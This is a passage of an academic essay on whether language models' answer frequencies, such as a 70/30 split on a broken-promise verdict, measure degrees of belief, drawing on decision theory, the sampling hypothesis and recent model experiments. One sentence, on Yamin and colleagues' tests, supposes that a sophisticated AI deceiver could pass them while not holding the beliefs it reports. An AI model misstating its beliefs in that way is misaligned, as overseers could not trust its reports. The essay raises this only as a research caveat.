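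Icard's more interesting exception is limited memory. Suppose an agent must guess whether a coin lands heads 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, and can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99 per cent until the first tail and 90 per cent from then on. It is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then a tail has almost certainly come up whatever the coin's bias. An agent that instead returns to guessing 99 per cent with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees a head is right at least 77 per cent of the time, however long the sequence.

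A second example is closer to a model that starts every run afresh. A driver will meet 35 stop signs, each with a 10 per cent chance of a hidden patrol officer who will fine her 20 if she doesn't stop. Stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K* in wear on the car. Her best plan is to count the signs, stop at 32 and skip three, at an expected cost of 27.1. If she can't remember earlier signs, she does better to skip each one with probability 0.1, at an expected cost of 27.4, than to always stop (28.1) or always skip (70). Similarly, a model whose answers across many conversations were meant to reflect a 70/30 division of public opinion would have to randomise in each one. The frequencies of its answers would then show its estimate of public opinion.

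Zollman considers poor memory perhaps the strongest argument for randomising, but finds a problem with it too. A professor must turn just after the second of two identical barns, and at each barn she forgets whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early 0 and driving past the turn 1. Her best plan is to turn at each barn with probability 1/4, which has an expected value of 9/8. Yet when she reaches a barn, she can calculate a 3/7 chance that it is the second, so turning for certain now seems to be worth 9/7, and she would abandon the plan.

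### Mixtures as other players' beliefs

Many game theorists now interpret a player's mixed strategy as other players' uncertainty about what that player will do, rather than as the player randomising. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match. The game's only equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, gives each side of each coin a probability of one half. The older reading is that both players randomise, whereas on the newer one Ann picks a side without randomising, and the one half is Bob's uncertainty about which side she will pick. Zollman describes the newer reading as a kind of consensus among theorists who study what players know and believe.

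The economist John Harsanyi showed how the newer reading could work. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly from day to day, and only that player knows by how much. Ann always picks the side that is better for her that day, without randomizing, but her choice looks random to Bob because he can't see her payoffs. As the variations shrink, the probabilities of the players' choices approach those of the equilibrium.

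On this reading, the 0.7 in the promise case would be the researcher's credence about the verdict the model will give next. The model might have a definite reason for its verdict in every run, and the probability would reflect only that the researcher doesn't know the reason.

### Varying preferences and deliberate coin flips

Economists use a similar idea, called random utility, to study individual choice. The agent always picks the option it values most at the time, but its values change with mood, information or the wording of the question. An option's share of the choices is the probability that the agent values it most. Suppose the advantage of "wrong" over "not wrong" varies between runs along a bell curve. If 70 per cent of the answers are "wrong", the average advantage is about half a standard deviation. The preference could be slight and hardly vary, or strong and vary a great deal,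 so the share alone measures neither the strength of the preference nor how much it varies. Random-utility models make testable predictions about moral choices as well as gambles, but a single 70–30 split is not enough to test them.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, compared this explanation with two others, that people make mistakes and that they vary their answers on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose between lotteries, such as one paying 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and one paying 32, 45, 45 or 56. When repeats of a question were far apart, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the same question came three times in a row, and the students knew it would, 71 per cent still did so. Twenty-nine per cent of the students gave up a token at least once to have a computer choose for them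 by tossing a coin.

The students changed their answers almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. They took a median of seven seconds over a hard question the first time and about two over each immediate repeat, which suggests that they weren't thinking it through again. Indifference explained little, since differences in expected utility couldn't account for where the variation occurred. Two coders agreed on how to classify the questionnaire answers of 52 students who had changed their answers between immediate repeats. Of these students, 41 said they had done it deliberately, usually to hedge, and one said the options were equally good. The conclusion depends on a student's preferences staying fixed from one immediate repeat to the next. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the basic finding and linked the variation to conflicts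 between salient features of the lotteries, not to the difficulty of the task.

Moral considerations can produce the same behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva let people choose between $13 for each of three participants and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for a second person and $1 for a third. Over three consecutive repeats, 24 of 57 people varied their answer. Their later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), describes an experiment in which about a third of subjects chose a coin flip between €7.50 for themselves alone and €5 each for themselves and another person. Only 6 per cent chose a coin flip when both options were goods for themselves. The survey also cites evidence that the chances people choose when they randomise are related to how confident they say they are. This gives some support for reading a chosen frequency as a sign of confidence,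 but the confidence is in a decision, not in the truth of a claim.

People who strictly prefer to randomise violate expected utility theory or can't fully rank their options. In one model, such people score each option on several scales of value and judge it by its worst score. Suppose keeping the promise scores 3 for loyalty and 0 for need, while breaking it scores 0 for loyalty and 7 for need. Either act has a worst score of 0. Keeping the promise with probability 0.7 gives an expected score of 2.1 on both scales, and no other mixture has a better worst score. A cautious agent would therefore keep the promise 70% of the time, even though breaking it has the higher top score. It would do so without assigning any probability to the claim that breaking the promise is wrong.

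### Ties and incomparable options

In some moral choices, either act is permissible. Zollman describes a father who can attend his daughter's softball game or his son's concert but not both, and who might toss a coin to treat his children equally. A shelter with more applicants than beds could hold a lottery for the same reason. In the hotel evacuation, a lottery could give each of the four guests an equal chance of deciding where the robot goes. The robot would then go to the group of three 75 per cent of the time, because three of the four guests would call it there. The father's children have equal chances only until the coin lands, and the disappointed child could then ask for another toss.

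The promise question is different because its answer is a verdict. If keeping and breaking the promise are both permissible, then breaking it isn't wrong, and a model that gets this right should answer "not wrong" in all 100 runs. A tie between the acts could explain split answers only if the researcher had asked which act to perform.

Even then, the acts might be incomparable instead of equal. Philosophers distinguish these possibilities with a small-improvement test. Suppose breaking the promise would also save the stranger a £5 taxi fare. If the two acts had been equal, this small improvement would make breaking the promise the better act. If it still seems neither better nor worse than keeping the promise, the acts were not equal. Loyalty to the dying friend and help for the stranger may not be comparable precisely enough for £5 to matter.

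A researcher could test a model by asking which act it would perform, 100 times with the fare and 100 times without. If the acts are exactly tied, the model should nearly always break the promise once the fare is added, whereas if they are incomparable, the fare should make little difference. But a noisy chooser might also barely respond to £5, so the researcher could also ask the model to choose between helping the stranger with the fare saved and helping without it. If it always picks the version with the fare saved but remains split over the promise, simple noise is a poor explanation. People can behave like this, as none of Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied when choosing between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103. However, a model would give the same results if the weight it gave to loyalty and need changed from run to run, so the test is better at ruling out a tie than at establishing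 incomparability.

### What models do when told to randomise

A 70/30 split can be a mixed strategy only if the model is able to carry one out. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. The failure occurs before the decoder draws a token. On some tasks, the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, and the interface allowed at most 2.

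Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models told to answer "1" 49 per cent of the time answered "0" almost every time. They also gave models a genetics problem where the best policy was to assign a fragment to gene A 40 per cent of the time. The models worked out this policy but almost never chose A.

More recent models have the same difficulty. *Do Language Models Mix?* gave six current models target probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. When the targets were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier action, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only six of 960 replies. Post-training seems to be partly responsible. Jang and colleagues found that the distance between the distribution requested from OLMo-2 and the one it produced grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

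Games that call for randomness produce similar results. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knew the models' habits would have succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent against a truly random guard. In the matching-pennies experiment, equilibrium required the row player to choose each action half the time, but at the largest prize the models took the better-paid action in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. Several worked out the equilibrium first. One noted that it should be flipping a coin, but picked an action "since I have to pick one".

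When models seemed to mix evenly, the experimental design was often the cause. With symmetrical payoffs, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as row player. Each action came first in half the prompts, so its pooled share was 50 per cent even though the model always followed the same rule. If a researcher offered "wrong or not wrong" in some runs of the promise case and "not wrong or wrong" in others, the order of the options could produce a split there too. The result is also evidence against using ties to explain a split on a single, fixed prompt, because a model that breaks ties by position gives the same answer to that prompt every time.

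The language of the prompt also affects how random the answers are. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 picked random integers almost uniformly when prompted in English but collapsed completely in Chinese. A reason to randomise would apply equally in both languages.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) drew many answers to each prompt and rewarded those that were too rare among the other draws. For a coin with a 0.5 per cent chance of heads, a small model's probability of "heads" fell from 0.678 to 0.041. But when a model without such training splits its verdicts on the promise, it is unlikely to be carrying out a 70/30 plan unaided.

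### Telling a chosen lottery from the decoder's noise

A model can match stated probabilities much more closely when it has access to a random-number generator. *Do Language Models Mix?* offered models a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, the three commercial models used it every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3, about what chance alone would produce. When a model uses the tool, its decision to randomise appears in the text, separate from the decoder's own draws.

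Whether a model uses the tool is also evidence of its reasons. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of its decisions when the game was symmetrical, but in only 7 per cent when one of the row player's prizes was larger, although equilibrium required mixing in both. It seems to have used the tool to break ties rather than to be unpredictable. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and an opponent could not reliably profit against it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that strong models could be prompted to play more randomly, but stopped doing so against weaker opponents and exploited their patterns instead. A model's randomness is much more likely to be chosen if it depends on whether the model has a reason to be random.

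For the promise case, a researcher could offer the same tool alongside the question. A deliberate randomiser would state a rule before the draw, such as answering "wrong" if the number is below 0.7, and would follow it even when the result was "not wrong". With an open model, the researcher could also set the temperature to 0. A deliberate randomiser's answers should still split 70/30 over repeated runs, because the tool supplies the random numbers, not the decoder. Charging a small fee for the tool, as Agranov and Ortoleva did for their coin, would show whether the model preferred the lottery or was only willing to use it.

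Asking the model afterwards whether it varied its answers on purpose would be much less informative because, unlike the students in the lottery experiment, a model in a fresh run can't remember its earlier choices. The reasoning it writes before each verdict is better evidence. If that reasoning supports "wrong" in 70 runs and "not wrong" in 30, and the model never mentions a lottery or uses the tool, then it probably hasn't chosen the split. If it does set a threshold of 0.7, the researcher still has to find out why. The model might be trying to give the stranger a 30 per cent chance of help, or it might be 70 per cent confident that the breach is wrong and mistakenly be answering in proportion to that confidence.

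## Can a propensity to produce samples itself be a degree of belief?

An agent that could look up its own credence of 0.7 in "wrong" and wanted to be right would answer "wrong" every time. This would be harder if the 0.7 weren't stored anywhere and the agent could only imagine one possibility at a time. Icard suggests that human minds often work like this. On the sampling hypothesis, a person has an internal model of, say, the weather that produces different possibilities on different runs. Her credence in rain is the model's sampling propensity for rain, meaning the chance that a run produces a rainy day. If that is right, some credences are chances of producing something, and answer frequencies might be evidence of such chances.

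A chance isn't always a credence. A roulette wheel, for example, has a 1/38 chance of landing on 7 but has no beliefs. Icard therefore requires a propensity to meet the same three conditions as any other credence: it must reflect how plausible the possibilities seem to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's utilities to guide action.

### A network that stores probabilities in what it produces

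Icard illustrates the idea with a small neural network that imagines rooms. It has five units, which stand for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Each pair of units has a weight, which is positive if the two things tend to occur together and negative if they don't. The network repeatedly picks a unit at random and switches it on with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ⁿ),

where *n* is the sum of the weights that link it to the units currently on. If *n* is 0.85, the probability is 0.70. After enough steps, the units that are on make up one sampled room.

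To learn about rooms with a window and a lamp, we hold those two units on and let the others vary. The network then produces a chair 81 per cent of the time. With the stove and the sink held on instead, it produces a chair only 24 per cent of the time. Ten weights determine all 80 conditional probabilities of this kind. A network with 40 units would have more than a trillion possible rooms but only 780 weights.

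This answers an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that a mind couldn't store a probability for every combination of things it might learn. The figure of 0.81 describes what the network tends to produce. It isn't written anywhere in the network, and anyone who wants to use it has to run the network and look at the results.

### From samples to decisions

A sampling propensity affects behaviour only through some rule for using the samples, and Icard gives two. Under rule A, an agent that has to say which hypothesis is true draws samples and reports the most frequent hypothesis, breaking ties at random. Under rule B, an agent that has to act adds up each action's utility across the samples and takes the action with the highest total. As the number of samples grows, rule B approaches a full calculation of expected utility.

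Suppose an agent's propensity to sample "wrong" in the promise case is 0.7. With one sample, rule A reports "wrong" with probability 0.7. With three samples, at least two must be "wrong", which has probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78. For rule B, suppose that needlessly failing the stranger is five times as bad as wrongly breaking the promise. After three samples, the agent breaks the promise if even one is "not wrong", because the total badness across the samples is then at least 5 for keeping it and at most 2 for breaking it.

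| Samples drawn | Probability of saying "wrong" (rule A) | Probability of breaking the promise (rule B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With eleven samples, the agent usually says that breaking the promise is wrong and usually breaks it anyway, much like an agent that knows its credence is 0.7 and weighs the stakes. With one sample, it acts as if the sampled verdict were certain, so it would make the same choice even if failing to help were fifty times as bad.

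The answer frequency equals the propensity only if the agent draws one or two samples. With more, it overstates the propensity for the more likely verdict and understates the other. A researcher who counts 70 "wrong" answers in 100 runs should infer a propensity of 0.70 if each answer rests on one sample, about 0.64 if it rests on three, and about 0.58 if it rests on eleven. The researcher can't tell from the verdicts alone which of these is correct, or whether the agent drew extra samples or used a lower temperature. Drawing three samples would turn a propensity of 0.70 into an answer frequency of 0.78, and so would lowering the temperature to about 0.66.

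### Evidence that people answer from samples

Rule A with one sample would explain why people match probabilities. In a typical experiment, participants predict which of two events will come next, and one of them occurs on 70 per cent of trials. Many participants predict the more common event about 70 per cent of the time, instead of every time.

A group can match probabilities without any sampling, for example if 70 per cent of its members always give one answer and the rest always give the other, so individual response patterns are more informative. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which more than 100 people learned to sort items into two categories and then classified seven test items. The group's average answers matched a calculation that weighted every possible sorting rule by its probability, but each person's answers were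 more consistent with one another than that calculation predicts. Each participant seemed to have picked one or a few rules, with more probable rules picked more often, and applied them throughout.

Drawing so few samples can be sensible. If an agent's propensity is 0.7 and matches the true chances, the agent is right 58 per cent of the time with one sample, 61 per cent with three and 67 per cent with eleven, and no number of samples can raise this above 70 per cent. Samples also take time that the agent could use for further decisions. Vul and colleagues calculate that, if a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses and carrying out a choice takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample, one sample per decision brings the most reward in the long run.

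People should then draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 published experiments on probability matching. For each experiment, they calculated how many cents per decision a participant would gain by always choosing the more likely option instead of matching. They estimated the number of samples from how strongly participants favoured that option. The correlation between the gain and the number of samples, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81.

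The experiments differed in other ways too, and nobody observed the samples. People who knew the probabilities exactly could have made the same choices if they chose less randomly as the stakes rose, following a "softmax" rule like the one a decoder uses. Icard finds this less plausible because the brain would have to compute the probabilities perfectly, and proposes a test with three options: one pays 2 if a hypothesis is true, another pays 2 if it is false, and the third pays slightly less than 1 either way. An agent that follows rule B never takes the third option, because one of the two gambles always has a higher total across its samples, whereas a softmax chooser could take it nearly a third of the time.

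Repeated guesses by one person are more direct evidence. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. If both guesses are samples with partly independent errors, their average should tend to be closer to the truth than either guess. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment and confirmed this:

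| Second guess | Participants | Mean squared error, first guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| After three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Vul and Pashler had also found that averaging helped more after a three-week delay, as expected if people forget their first guess and sample again. In the replication, averaging improved on the first guess by about the same amount with and without the delay, though it improved on the second guess more after the delay. The results don't show that the guesses came from a store of probabilities. The request for a different guess may have caused some of the variation, and averaging would also reduce random noise around a single fixed estimate.

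Earlier experiments had found that people's predictions of everyday quantities, such as human lifespans, were close to optimal. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei point out that these results are averages over many individuals. They argue, in a passage that Vul and colleagues quote, that if two samples per person explain the data, the account is qualitatively different from a Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues reply that taking a few samples can be the best way to approximate a Bayesian calculation. But if someone only ever consults two samples, the 0.7 may only describe a memory that she hardly uses, rather than capture her own viewpoint.

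### How samples become stated probabilities

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, extend the hypothesis to the probabilities that people state. Someone who remembers throwing one ball at a coconut, and hitting it, shouldn't conclude that she always hits. In their model, she adds β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses before she works out the proportion. If *S* of her *N* samples are hits, she states a probability of

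(*S* + β) / (*N* + 2β).

With β = 1, a single remembered hit gives 2/3 instead of 1. An agent with a propensity of 0.7 that draws three samples would then state a confidence of 0.62 on average, but under rule A it would answer "wrong" 78 per cent of the time. The agent would be sincere in both, even though its stated confidence is lower than its propensity and its answer frequency is higher.

Zhu and colleagues tested the Bayesian Sampler by asking 59 students for the chances of various kinds of English weather, such as "icy", "icy and frosty", and "frosty" given that it is icy. The students' answers broke the laws of probability, largely in the ways the model predicts. The Bayesian Sampler best fit the average answers of 40 students. A rival model, in which people misread some of the instances they recall, best fit those of 18. In a second experiment with 84 students, the Bayesian Sampler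 did best for 52 and the rival for 32. The comparison was less clear for individual answers, which the rival fit as well or better if both models could use large samples.

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, looked at how much repeated judgements vary. The variance is smallest near 0 and 1 and largest in the middle, as it would be if people counted a few samples. A fixed amount of noise around a settled estimate would make it roughly constant. Their analysis favours the view that people draw a small number of samples and adjust the result in the way the Bayesian Sampler describes. This is better evidence for sampling than probability matching is, because it uses how the variance changes across the probability scale, not just the fact that judgements vary.

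### Samples that may not express a credence

Some judgements don't fit the hypothesis. Suppose a die has five red faces and one green. Any adult who has to guess a single roll will say red, but an agent following rule A would say green one time in six if it took one sample, and about 7 per cent of the time if it took three. Icard concludes that people don't sample in such obvious cases, or that something overrides the samples. Over a series of rolls, however, people sometimes do guess each colour in proportion to its probability.

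Icard also thinks it very likely that P and NP, two classes of computational problem, are different. This confidence comes from expert opinion and mathematical evidence, not from imagining more situations where they differ than where they don't. The promise case may be similar. One can imagine the stranger bleeding to death or merely late for a train, but once the facts are fixed, it's unclear how a sample in which breaking the promise is wrong would differ from one in which it isn't. Perhaps only the reasons that come to mind would vary. The propensity might then measure how easily each reason comes to mind, which may not match how good the reason is.

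How readily an outcome comes to mind can also depend on how bad it would be. A hiker who sees a snake may think first that it could be dangerous, even where few snakes are dangerous. The psychologist Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed that minds sample extreme outcomes far more often than their probability warrants, to avoid overlooking them. They estimated that a driver deciding whether to send a text would need 700 million samples at the true frequency to have an even chance of imagining a disaster. If samples were weighted by utility, a single sample would be a disaster more than 99 per cent of the time. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that this bias may be a rational use of limited time and mental resources.

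If the sampling propensity is the credence, however, it is hard to say what baseline the mind exceeds when it overweights disasters. Icard tentatively accepts that the hiker's mind treats a dangerous snake as probable, because the fear affects what she does. But under rule B, the danger would then count twice, once in how often the snake comes to mind and again in its utility, unless the rule corrected for this. A model might likewise mention the dying friend in most of its reasoning because a betrayal would be so serious, and its 0.7 would then reflect seriousness as well as probability.

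Other imaginings seem unrelated to credence. Someone might keep picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare without expecting it to or acting any differently. Icard leaves open how to distinguish these from genuine samples. The problem is worse for a language model, because it will write a story about a broken promise as readily as it will answer a question about one.

In *Uncertainty without All the Doubt* (2015), the philosopher Norby draws a more sceptical conclusion from some of the same psychology. According to Icard, Norby describes "proto-credences" that are close to sampling propensities but denies that they are genuine subjective probabilities. Norby also argues that degrees of belief, as philosophers usually conceive of them, poorly describe the states people ordinarily use to make decisions. Icard claims only that a state that meets the three conditions is one useful kind of subjective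 probability, and that there may be others.

### Coherence for free

Philosophers usually treat coherence as a norm for credences. But an agent whose credences are sampling propensities can't violate it, because the chances that a run will and won't output "rain" always add up to 1. One might object that if sampling propensities can't violate the norm, they aren't the kind of state it applies to.

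Icard replies that the norm should apply to how people use their internal models. In one experiment, people judged that an English word was more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as its second-to-last letter, although every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that position. They may have searched their memories separately for each pattern and found the "ing" words easier to recall. Each search would have coherent propensities, and their mistake would be comparing the results as if they came from one search.

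The same reply would apply to a model that gives "wrong" a share of 0.74 under one prompt and "not wrong" a share of 0.41 under another. Each sampling process would be coherent, and the model's fault would be using both for one question. The model could still be criticized on that ground, but an agent could have a different credence for every way of asking a question. Icard accepts that these probabilities shift with context and framing. Coherence also becomes useless as evidence of belief, because a roulette wheel's propensities are just as coherent. The case for calling a propensity a credence then depends entirely on the conditions about viewpoint, evidence and action.

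### What a language model does with its samples

In Icard's account, an agent uses samples to make a decision. When a model answers the promise question in one token, the sample is itself the answer, and no later step uses it to decide what to report. Describing this as rule A with a single sample would not distinguish the model from a spinner with "wrong" painted on 70 per cent of its face.

The sampled verdict can still influence what the model writes next. If the model then advises the user as though the verdict were settled, it is in effect following rule B with one sample. It acts on the verdict but ignores the size of the stakes, so it meets the condition about action only weakly.

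A model that reasons before it answers comes closer. Its overall probability of "wrong", like the 0.81 in the furniture network, then appears nowhere in the computation. The model may also use possibilities to reach a decision. It might describe the friend's family finding out, then the stranger missing the last train home, and compare the two before choosing an act. If the choice also depended on how bad each outcome would be, this would resemble rule B with two samples.

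But the possibilities in one chain of reasoning aren't independent, because the network writes each one in response to the text before it. Icard discusses a similar effect in people. Experimenters spun a wheel of numbers before asking what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. We would expect this if people started from the number on the wheel and sampled too briefly to get far from it. A chain that opens with the dying friend may likewise stay close to that thought, so five possibilities in it may be worth little more than one.

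Separate drafts avoid this problem. Suppose software has the model write eleven drafts in fresh runs and returns the majority verdict. This is rule A with eleven samples. If the model has a propensity of 0.7 to reach a given verdict in each draft, the software returns that verdict with a frequency of 0.92. The vote therefore makes the final answers a worse measure of the propensity. It also gives the propensity more of the role that Icard requires, because a decision now depends on a set of samples.

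The stakes still don't affect the result of a simple vote. To follow rule B, the system would need a further step that compared the possible acts across all the drafts. If an engineer writes that step, the engineer rather than the model decides that seven drafts in ten should count as a probability of 0.7. The evidence of a credence would be better if the model, without being instructed to, requested more drafts when more was at stake and treated a six-to-five split as less settled than a unanimous one.

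The drafts would also have to express the system's own viewpoint and not just reproduce the opinions of different writers. New evidence could help to show which they do. If the model were told that the friend had released the speaker from the promise, the share of "wrong" verdicts should fall whether the drafts express a credence or are a good forecast of what people would say. It would be more informative to tell the model that most people who condemn the breach had copied their view from one preacher. A forecast of people's verdicts could stay at 70/30, but a credence based on how many people agreed should move towards one half.

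## Do answer frequencies agree with what models report, bet and do?

A credence affects many kinds of response, so if a model's answer frequencies measure its credences, they should agree with its reports, bets and other actions. Researchers have mostly tested such agreement on factual questions, usually measuring confidence by a stated number or a token probability rather than by repeated sampling. Their results are still relevant to answer frequencies, because at a temperature of 1 the frequency of a one-token answer converges to its token probability, though this link is less direct for models that reason before answering.

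### One number behind many decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single hidden number per case could predict everything a model said and did about that case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition of a survey experiment had produced a higher average than the other.

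For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, once each, at a temperature of 1. Three were questions about how likely the claim was, one of which required a number. The other 13 called for decisions, and 12 of these came in matched sets of three. In one set, one prompt was an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another described missing a case as four times as bad as a needless test, and a third offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. An agent that maximises expected value treats all three alike, because if *p* is the probability of disease, 4*p* exceeds 1 − *p* only when *p* is above 0.2.

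Smolin and Wilder write *z* for the hidden degree of belief and assume that the odds of a "yes" decision depend on it as follows:

ln(odds of "yes") = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

The ratio −α/β sets the threshold at which the model answers "yes" half the time, and β determines how sharply its decisions change there. If the threshold is 0.2 and β = 3, the model screens a patient 83 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 8 per cent when *z* is 0.1. With the same threshold and β = 1, the figures are 63 and 31 per cent.

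The researchers inferred a hidden number, *z*, from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other responses combined.

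The fitted thresholds show whether "20 per cent" means the same to a model as it does in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed threshold in all three framings. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief, but not hold them directly as probabilities.

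A sceptic could reply that every prompt about a patient contains the same age, weight and medical history, so a model may respond consistently only because those facts influence each response in the same way. A dispositional theorist would accept that consistency as a credence, but a functionalist who wants an inner state would ask for more evidence. Smolin and Wilder provide a little more with a further experiment. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several lines of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities stated for a case. Responses that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different reasoning about the same case.

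This supports the idea that a model partly forms its judgement anew in each run. If so, 100 fresh runs of a question sample many different states, and a 70/30 split is an average over them.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that affects a model's decisions but is missing from its stated probabilities. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model states 30 per cent for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the condition in 40 of them. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether they have the condition, it should be no more common among those 40 than among the other 60.

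All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed, counting GPT-5 separately at each of two levels of reasoning. The failures were small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Knowing the model's decision in addition to its stated number reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by only about 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

Another of their tests allows a model to choose at random, as long as its choices shift towards those that suit an ill patient as its stated probability rises. The choices clearly met this requirement in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in only one. The requirement is much weaker than requiring frequency to equal credence. A model that diagnosed 10 per cent of patients at a stated probability of 0.3, and 95 per cent at 0.4, would pass. Yamin and colleagues add that even a model that passed both tests might not hold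 the beliefs it reports, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

### Changing a model's confidence from inside

Correlations like these can't establish that confidence causes the decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an attempt to change a model's confidence and see whether its decisions change too.

The experimenters first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence by the token probability of the option it chose. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they recalculated them at a temperature of 4.1, which best matched confidence to accuracy on a separate set of questions. With two possible answers, a raw probability of 0.97 becomes a calibrated confidence of 0.70 at that temperature, but sampling the model at a temperature of 1 would still produce that answer in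 about 97 runs out of 100. The calibrated figures explained more than twice as much of the model's later behaviour as the raw ones.

The experimenters measured abstention by repeating the questions with a fifth option, not answering, and telling the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of questions. A rise of 0.1 in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

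They also counted how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, with the options in varying order. This count predicted abstention far less well than the token probability did. However, the comparison isn't a fair test of answer frequencies, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has an answer frequency of 1 but an accuracy of 0.

The intervention itself used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations the experimenters could read and alter. They proceeded as follows:

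1. From questions that the model had answered correctly, they picked 25 on which it gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 on which the two were close.
2. They averaged the activations for each group, taken at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the activations that runs from low to high confidence.
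3. While the model processed 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this direction to its activations, or subtracted it, and left the prompt unchanged.

Without interference, Gemma abstained on 28 per cent of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7 per cent. Gemma's answers were no more accurate under the push towards high confidence. It got 54 per cent of them right, compared with 59 per cent under the push towards low confidence.

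A statistical analysis attributed 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into abstention. The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma always gave its most probable option and abstaining was one of the options, so a shift of probability away from abstaining is very nearly the change in behaviour. The experimenters also built the direction from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a general willingness to answer. The evidence would be stronger if the same direction changed the odds at which Gemma would bet, or how often it asked for help.

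In all four models tested, the confidence a model stated about its earlier answer also predicted abstention, but it correlated only weakly with the token probability (0.3 to 0.4). Combining the two measures predicted abstention better than either did alone. Gemma's activations just before its answer predicted each measure much better than the other measure did. Both measures may therefore reflect only part of a richer state, in which case no single number, including an answer frequency, would capture a model's confidence.

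### Bets, searches and objections

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found much less agreement in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, 2025). They first tested whether the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin. If a market puts heads at 25 per cent, someone with $100 who wants the most money on average should stake all of it on heads. Someone who values money by its logarithm should stake about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got both answers right.

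Pal and colleagues then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured confidence by token probabilities and by stated numbers. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side that its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. Each model mostly picked the same side under both ways of valuing money, so the mismatches weren't random slips.

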